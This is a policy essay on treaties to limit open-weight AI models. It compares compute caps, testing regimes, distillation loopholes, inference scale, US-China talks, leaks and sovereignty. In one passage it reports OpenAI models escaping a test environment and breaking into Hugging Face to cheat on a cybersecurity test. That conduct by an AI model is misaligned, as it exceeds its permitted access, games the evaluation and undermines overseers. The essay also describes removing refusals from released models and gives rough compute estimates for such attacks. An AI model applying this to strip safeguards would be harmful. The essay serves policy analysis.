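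None of this would reliably catch a small secret project. Scher cites a finding that about half of the new methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from work that used fewer than eight H100-equivalents, and the draft would let anyone keep sixteen unmonitored. Researchers usually need larger experiments to learn whether an idea works in a big model, and those are easier to notice. But AI systems already do some of the research, and a copy of such a system is much harder to find than a human researcher. Countries outside the treaty could also continue the research. The MIRI Technical Governance Team admits that their discoveries might eventually cancel the members' advantage in chips, although it expects this would take a country with little computing power many years.

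There are strong objections to the ban even if it would work. Members would have to stop people from teaching and publishing forbidden methods. In the United States, this would immediately raise the questions in Daniel Bernstein's encryption case, and it would be harder to defend than a licence for model weights, because people write research papers to communicate ideas. The draft cites the encryption export rules as a precedent for controlling research, but those rules did not stop anyone from learning the mathematics. The draft acknowledges that precedents show only that governments can adopt a measure.

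A government that can monitor researchers and decide what they may study could also use that power against its critics. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan creates this risk, but argue that one company or state in sole control of superintelligence would threaten freedom much more. That may persuade people who think superintelligence is near, but people who doubt it would see the plan as a large and certain loss of freedom to prevent a loss that might not happen.

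### A looser design

Baker and colleagues assume that no treaty can indefinitely stop a given level of AI ability from spreading, so they would use the time before it spreads to prepare defences. Their design covers only the largest projects and could enforce many different rules. In one example, developers would have to test how much each new leading model helps people obtain weapons of mass destruction, and deal with any serious risk before offering the model to large numbers of users.

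Developers would declare their large data centres and what they had used them for. Inspectors would check that the model in use was the one declared, that it had passed its tests, and that no large amount of computing had gone unreported. To protect company secrets, the tests could run on secured computers that report little more than whether the model passed.

Inspectors are much more likely to find 5,000 hidden chips than 17, and ordinary researchers would hardly notice such a treaty. Governments could also require models to pass the tests before their weights are published. Baker and colleagues describe limits on chip production or on very expensive experiments as a costly way to slow the spread of abilities when defenders need more time.

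The two plans differ mainly over whether to trust tests. Baker and colleagues would let developers build stronger models and restrict those that tests show to be dangerous. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can predict when a dangerous ability will appear, so developers who wait for a test to reveal one might build a model that the treaty should prevent. They are surely right that current tests can miss abilities. But a limit low enough to make testing unnecessary also rules out many harmless models, including some that companies released in 2025.

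### Models that already exist

Neither plan can take back weights that people have downloaded. According to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the proposed limit by mid-2025, many of them open. They consider it infeasible to stop people from using these models, but feasible to stop large modifications. The draft therefore sets a stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of any model that existed before the agreement.

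A common rule of thumb shows how much this permits:

training operations ≈ 6 × weights used for each token × tokens of training text

Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights for each token, so 10^23 FLOP would allow further training on about 160 billion tokens. O'Brien and colleagues needed only about 300 million tokens to attack their filtered models. Training K3 on that many tokens would take about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, a fiftieth of the level at which monitoring begins. The limit would not prevent such an attack or the removal of refusals, which takes far less compute.

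It would apply to the attacker that OpenAI imagined when it tested gpt-oss. At $2.50 per chip-hour, a million dollars would rent enough computing for nearly 6 × 10^23 FLOP, well over the limit, on hundreds of chips that inspectors would be monitoring. Baker and colleagues' checks would probably miss this project, so the stricter treaty does better here. But a patient attacker could buy 16 H100s and reach 10^23 FLOP in six months, or in about ten weeks on the draft's faster assumptions. The limit on chips is therefore much less effective at enforcing this rule than at enforcing the main one.

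Developers could also get around a training limit through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Ansari cites research showing that a developer could train a powerful "teacher" above a legal limit, never sell it, and use it to produce a cheaper "student" below the limit. The MIRI draft would forbid a new teacher of this kind, but developers could still use existing models as teachers. Training a student with 10 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of a teacher's answers takes about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, so it would need no permission. Sixteen H100s could do it in less than two weeks. Generating the teacher's answers takes more computing than that, but the draft doesn't count it as training.

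A company with a closed model can refuse to answer dangerous questions and cut off customers who seem to be collecting answers for training. With a released model, anyone can remove the refusals and then train another model on its answers. Distillation, which trains a "student" model on a "teacher" model's answers, usually transfers abilities that the teacher already has, so it mostly helps small models catch up. It still matters for misuse because it gives models that fit on a home computer abilities that would otherwise need a server. A treaty could count the computing used to train the teacher towards the student's total, but inspectors would have to work out where the training text came from, which is difficult because much of the internet now contains text written by AI.

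Limits on training come too late if an existing model is dangerous to run. Scher and colleagues concede this, and write that governments would then also have to control inference, with more invasive measures. In August 2025 they didn't think existing models were obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. Sixteen months later, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performs about as well at hacking as Claude Mythos 5. People would still have access to that ability even if a treaty on training took effect tomorrow.

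### One copy or ten thousand

Controls on computing can still limit what people do with a released model if the harm requires many copies. One copy is enough to advise someone on making a poison, but many must run in parallel to commit millions of personalised frauds, attack thousands of companies at once, or do large-scale AI research.

Suppose a group wants to run 10,000 copies of Kimi K3 around the clock, each writing 50 tokens a second. Together they write 500,000 tokens a second. A model performs roughly two operations for every weight it uses, so each token takes K3 about 208 billion. Chips usually work less efficiently when they write text than when they train, partly because they spend much of the time fetching weights from memory. If an H100 reaches 10 per cent of its top speed, it can produce about 476 tokens a second:

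500,000 tokens a second ÷ 476 tokens a second per chip ≈ 1,050 chips

That is 132 servers with eight chips each. They would cost about $26 million to buy or $63,000 a day to rent, and draw about 1.3 megawatts. The result depends heavily on the assumed 10 per cent, and good engineers might need several times fewer chips.

The MIRI draft would require the group to keep these chips in a monitored site. Satellites would probably miss the chips, because their 1.3 megawatts is far below the 10 megawatts that satellites can reliably detect, so inspectors would have to rely on records of who bought or rented them. Baker and colleagues' checks might not cover the operation, because it uses about 1,000 chips and the checks are designed for operations with several thousand. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not need to run at large scale to be dangerous.

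The group could also spread the chips over 66 sites with 16 in each. The draft forbids this, but it would be much easier than distributed training, because copies that work on separate tasks barely need to communicate. Each site would need chips with more memory than the H100, since 16 H100s can't hold K3. The H200 has enough memory, and it counts the same as the H100 under the draft because the limit is based only on chip speed.

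Smaller models would make hiding even easier. If distillation produced a model that could do the same job with a tenth of the weights in use, the group would need about 105 chips, or seven small sites. A fraudster might accept such a model today, since writing a convincing message doesn't require the strongest one. An attack on well-defended networks probably would require the strongest model, and as long as the best models need servers, the attacker would need to get many chips.

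## Washington and Beijing in 2026: could states agree to limit releases?

A government has the best chance of keeping a dangerous model out of circulation just before publication, when one company still holds the files and millions of people can't yet copy them. Few companies can train a strong model, and in late 2026 the leading open-weight models come from four Chinese ones: Moonshot AI (maker of Kimi), Z.ai (also called Zhipu, maker of GLM), DeepSeek, and Alibaba (maker of Qwen). Amazon, OpenAI and the French company Mistral also publish weights, but in early December the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, trailed Moonshot's by almost three months. Beijing and Washington could therefore stop most of the releases that matter, and Beijing could stop most of them without Washington's help.

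### China's position

The Chinese government can stop its companies from publishing weights, by law or by other means, as Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* The government allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so officials evidently thought the risk acceptable.

On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced K3, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "we must" encourage "open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster concludes from a close reading of the speech that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them, though some listeners took Xi's remark as a full endorsement of open weights. Xi offered four views on AI, and the one after openness was to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability". He ended by calling for better measures against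 loss of control. The phrase about open source also goes back to a Chinese AI plan of 2017, before today's language models existed.

*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, cites a Reuters report of 7 July that China's Ministry of Commerce had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu and discussed restricting the most advanced models. Officials also raised the idea of making the leak or theft of AI technology an offence under the National Security Law. This is a press account of private meetings, and no rule had followed when Cheung and Wang wrote in August.

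Cheung and Wang think Beijing is moving towards "tiered governance". Chen Bing of Nankai University gave the clearest version in May, at a meeting held by a branch of China's Supreme People's Court. Under Chen's scheme, developers would only have to register ordinary open models. Frontier models would be subject to a security assessment and export controls, and technology that bears on national security would generally stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, proposes a list of models whose weights may not be published, including any that could help someone make parts of a biological or chemical weapon or find weaknesses in computer systems. By late July the tiered approach was still a proposal, though a commentary account run by the state broadcaster was explaining it to the public.

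Huang's list is close to what a treaty would need, because it judges a model by what people could do with it. It would also have blocked models that Beijing has allowed, since the strongest Chinese ones are good at finding such weaknesses. In August, Webster thought a growing threat of hacking against Chinese interests might eventually lead Beijing to clamp down. Moonshot's K3 was then far behind the best American models, but in November the company still published K3.1 Pro, which is about as good at hacking as Claude Mythos 5. Either Beijing's limit is above that level, or officials will act only after an attack has hurt China.

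Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change the policy. Chinese internet users already face identity checks and surveillance on any platform where they could reach many people, and running the strongest models at full capacity can require hardware worth millions of dollars.

### Why Chinese companies give their models away

China is short of computing power. Cheung and Wang report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that the country had 5 per cent as much as the United States, which put China about two years behind. In 2025 the four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI, while their Chinese counterparts spent less than $40 billion. A company with few chips struggles to serve its customers and train its next model at the same time. If it publishes the weights, users can run the model on their own chips, and outside developers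 will improve the model for free.

Publication also helps Chinese chipmakers, who can tune their chips to a model when they have its files. They need the help because their chips are weaker. Liang estimated that it took four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's.

Foreign customers' distrust also gives Chinese companies a reason to release weights. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said in an interview that foreign customers "just don't accept your API", meaning a service that runs on the Chinese company's computers. They will accept a model they can run themselves. More than 100,000 variants of Qwen have appeared on Hugging Face, and Singapore's national AI programme built a model on Qwen.

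Beijing expects influence in return. In July, 29 countries became founding members of its World AI Cooperation Organization, which promises developing countries access to AI. The legal scholar Zhang Huibin writes that countries using Chinese models will "naturally accept" the technical standards that come with them. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) compares China's approach to Huawei's strategy in telecoms and writes that China gives away the weights, sells everything around them and profits from the dependence.

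These interests are strong but not permanent. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba kept Qwen 3 Max closed in order to sell access. Chinese media described a dispute inside Alibaba in January between engineers who wanted to publish everything and managers who wanted the revenue. If Chinese companies get enough chips to serve paying customers at home and abroad, more of them may choose revenue over open release. They would then resemble DuPont once it had a substitute to sell, and they would lose much less from a limit on releases.

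A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that Beijing is also calm because most people can't run the largest models at a scale that would threaten China, and the United States, the only country that can, has better models anyway. This argument is more convincing for states than for criminals, who may need only one server to attack a hospital.

### The American argument

In July 2026 the Trump administration threatened the Chinese developers. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of large-scale covert distillation from American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were possible, as was placement on the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply with certain goods. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, doubts that distillation explains K3's strength,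 and quotes OpenAI's Dean Ball saying much the same. A source told the news site Axios that every few months the leading American AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models.

Uren opposes an outright ban, partly because of an incident that same month. During a cybersecurity test, several OpenAI models escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face to cheat on the test. Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with closed American models, but the safeguards hindered them because the analysis involved sending the models real attack commands. They ran GLM-5.2 on their own hardware instead. It processed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days, and no sensitive data left the company's computers.

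Nvidia, which sells chips for running models, organised an industry letter in defence of open weights. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions*, the signatories urged Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". Masnick (2026) writes on Techdirt that OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, after people noticed their absence. More than 230 organisations eventually signed.

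Anthropic, which has never published a model's weights, did not sign the letter. Critics accused it of wanting a ban, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied. According to the dri.es blog post *Responsibility follows control*, Amodei called open models without dangerous abilities a public good and supported mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Masnick was unpersuaded and argued that Anthropic wanted to ban everything that makes open models good. The letter objects to "premature" restrictions, so its position is closer to Amodei's than the quarrel suggests. They disagree about when a restriction stops being premature, and Anthropic, Nvidia and the signatories that build on open models all have money at stake in the answer.

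Supporters of American open models want to compete with the Chinese ones. Uren's newsletter returned to the subject in November in *America Needs Homegrown Open-Weight Models*. A good American model would give companies like Hugging Face an alternative to GLM and weaken China's influence over developers abroad. It would do nothing about misuse, since people can strip an American model's safeguards as easily as a Chinese one's. It would also create an American industry with a reason to oppose limits on release.

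In *Where the Weight Lies* (Lawfare, 4 November 2026), Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers asked what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it and what it would mean for digital sovereignty. The answers depend on whom the ban binds. A ban on possession would require searches of private computers. A ban on business use could be enforced against banks and defence contractors, which are already audited, but hardly against a three-person start-up. Washington could order American websites to stop hosting the files, which would inconvenience many people, but Chinese sites host them too. A ban on publication would be the most effective, because it applies before copies exist. The American government can't impose one on Moonshot or Z.ai, so it would need Beijing's agreement.

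### What Trump and Xi agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. No official text or press account from those meetings describes an agreement to limit the release of weights.

The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi discussed AI regulation at their May meeting in Beijing and agreed to start talks between their governments. The White House fact sheet on the meeting, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, beef and rare earths but does not mention AI.

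Both sides issued official texts on AI after the September meeting in Washington. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, lists an "AI Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House's fact sheet, quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), includes both. According to the White House, the leaders also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese list uses "AI". Neither government defined an "incident". Publishing a dangerous model might count as one, but a warning after publication would come too late to prevent the release.

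The Americans had limited aims for dialogue. Kratsios wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report.

That report also says that Bessent, in a speech on 10 November before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Neither government came closer to discussing open weights. But "release" here includes selling access to a closed model, and comparing test methods doesn't commit either government to act on the results.

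The Shenzhen meeting took place on 19 November. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account presents this as Xi's own call. The only agreement it reports is to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship.

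Press accounts of the same meeting report two agreements that the Chinese account does not mention. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on basic safety rules without explaining what they were. Even if both agreements are real, a rule about military decisions would not affect Moonshot's publication plans. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

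The only international wording on open models agreed in 2026, as of early December, mildly favours publication. On 23 July, ministers from the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), which includes both countries, adopted APEC's Chengdu Statement (2026). It encourages members to support open-source models and projects that have "strong security assurance" during both development and use. The next day's APEC forum statement (2026) repeated the wording. Neither text defines "strong security assurance", sets a limit or creates a duty. A government could therefore cite the security condition to justify restricting dangerous releases, or the encouragement to justify continuing them.

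### The terms of a bargain

A mutual halt to releases would favor the United States. China would give up the models that win it users around the world, while the United States would give up weaker open models, and American companies that sell access to closed models would gain customers. Beijing could easily see such an offer as a way to preserve America's lead, which is how the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan.

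Washington would have to offer something else, most obviously computing power, since the lack of it is one of China's main reasons for publishing weights. But in November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said America's technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. More chips would help China train stronger models as well as serve customers, so an American president would want firm limits on release in return, and Congress might still refuse.

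A narrower understanding looks more feasible. Each government would test its own developers' strongest models before publication and hold back those that could help a beginner start an epidemic or attack essential systems. China already has Huang's proposed list, and the United States has an informal licensing system, though its rules were still secret in October. Amodei's proposal for mandatory tests would fit too. Both countries have reason to fear a model that lets a small group cause an epidemic, whichever country trained it. Agreeing on hacking would be harder, because each government hacks the other and neither would want to reveal what it considers dangerous.

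The two sides would need a common test for deciding when to publish an advanced model. Özcan and colleagues compared policies in China, the United States, the European Union and Britain and found no commonly adopted standard. The two sides could use the September dialogue to work on one.

Compliance would be unusually easy to observe for an AI agreement, because inspectors would not need to visit a data centre to learn that a company had put its weights on a public website. But they would learn this only after people had started downloading the weights, whereas nuclear inspectors hope to detect missing uranium before anyone has made a bomb from it. The agreement would therefore have to deter companies in advance, through penalties that governments could impose on identifiable firms. Either government could also give weights to an ally unnoticed, or publish them through a supposed thief and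 deny responsibility.

### Releases by others, and stolen weights

A third country could publish what China and the United States held back. Together they have about nine tenths of the computing power in the world's AI clusters, but that figure makes the risk look smaller than it is. Suppose a company in France or the Gulf wanted to train a model of Kimi K3's size on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × 104 billion weights used for each token × 30 trillion tokens ≈ 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP

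Running at 40 per cent of top speed, about 6,100 Nvidia H100 chips could do this in 90 days. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the 90 days would cost about $33 million. Many countries have struggled to hire people who can do the work, and failed experiments, data and skilled staff could multiply the bill several times over, but a rich state could still pay it.

An agreement between the United States and China would not be enough for long. It would have to bring in Europe and anyone else with a serious developer, preferably before they could match the withheld models. The United States has some leverage, because a third country would probably need American-designed chips, and Washington could allow their sale only to countries that followed the same release rules. The Montreal Protocol's members used trade in a similar way. The agreement would also delay the release of such models until someone defected.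 If a third country were a year behind, defenders would have that year to prepare, instead of the few months they get now.

The other way around an agreement is to steal or leak the weights, and leaks have already happened. In early 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the files for anyone to download. A year later an employee of a Mistral customer leaked a model that Mistral had not published. Both leaks came from people outside the developer who had legitimate copies. A developer that keeps its weights on its own servers is much better protected.

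A model withheld from release could still be stolen. The largest models' files run to hundreds of gigabytes or more, so a company can watch for unusually large transfers and cap the speed at which data leaves its servers. A spy agency may have the skill to get round these defences, and publicly available models are making that skill more common. But an agency that had stolen a leading model would usually prefer to keep it secret, since publishing it would give it to every rival. People who steal for a cause or out of spite would not hesitate to publish it. Beijing's idea of treating the theft of AI technology as a security offence would help deter theft, as would common security standards for any model that fails the release test. A theft would defeat the agreement only for the stolen model, not for its successors.

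### Countries that can run a model but not train one

The strongest objection to limits on release comes from countries that would have no say in them. Most governments can run a leading model even though they can't train one. Even for Kimi K3, the chips would cost about $1.6 million, which is less than many ministries spend on software. With the weights on its own computers, a hospital service can use patients' records without sending them abroad, a tax office can inspect and test the system it relies on, and a university can teach the model a language that no foreign company finds it profitable to support.

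A closed service offers none of this security. Its owner can raise the price, change the model or withdraw it, and the owner's government can order a shutdown, as Washington in effect did with two Anthropic models in June. Gu Lingyun of Peking University describes open weights as digital infrastructure that affects sovereignty. Zhang and a co-author point out that a state's own agencies can be cut off even from a closed model made by a domestic company. Dries Buytaert, the software developer who wrote the dri.es post, adds that control of the software matters, not its country of origin. On this view, an Indonesian ministry that runs Qwen on its own servers is more independent than one that rents a service from a friendly country.

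This independence has limits. A government that builds on Qwen can't have its existing copy taken away, but it depends on Alibaba for the next version, on a chip supplier, and often on Chinese companies for related services. Its model may also carry China's political censorship, since Chinese developers train some of it into the weights.

Supporters of a treaty could answer that it would limit only dangerous models. This is a good answer while dangerous abilities are rare, but it gets weaker as they become a normal part of strong models. That has largely happened with hacking, because a model that programs well also tends to be good at finding flaws. The treaty would then keep countries without their own developers permanently behind, while the two richest AI powers, which wrote the rule, were exempt from it at home. The nuclear treaty has a similar inequality, and many of its members still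 resent it after more than fifty years. But they got help with nuclear energy in return, and few of them had wanted a bomb, whereas nearly all of them want AI.

Developers could instead give governments private copies under strict security. Each copy would add to the risk of a leak. If 100 governments held one and each had a 1 per cent chance of losing it in a year, the chance that at least one would do so is about 63 per cent:

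1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

The alternative is to run the model in the customer's country on sealed hardware that the developer can't switch off and the customer can't copy from. Engineers would still have to show that such hardware can resist a government that physically holds it. Until they do, negotiators will have to choose between preventing leaks and giving independence to the countries that use the model. They should expect those countries to refuse an agreement that gives them neither the weights nor a guaranteed substitute.

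### Use that moves out of sight

Critics also argue that restrictions would hide the use of open models without reducing it. Hugging Face publishes download counts, and many people who modify a model post the result there, so researchers can follow what happens to it. Hosting companies keep records of their customers. If Washington banned Chinese models, people could rename the files and share them over peer-to-peer networks. A company that used one would have a reason to conceal it, and a researcher who reported a dangerous flaw in one would be admitting to an offence. Attackers already hide what they use, so a ban would change little for them.

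Strict rules in one country could drive innovation overseas, as the industry letter warned, and developers who left would be beyond the reach of that country's inspectors. A contributor to Just Security argues that export controls can gain time but can't determine who leads in AI once open weights and the communities that modify them have spread around the world.

This is a very good argument against banning models that people already have. It is much weaker against a limit on future releases, because nobody can hide a file they never received. Some people who wanted the withheld model would use older open models instead, which would stay legal and visible. Others would pay for a closed service, whose owner can see their requests, and a few would look for a stolen copy or a release from a country outside the agreement.
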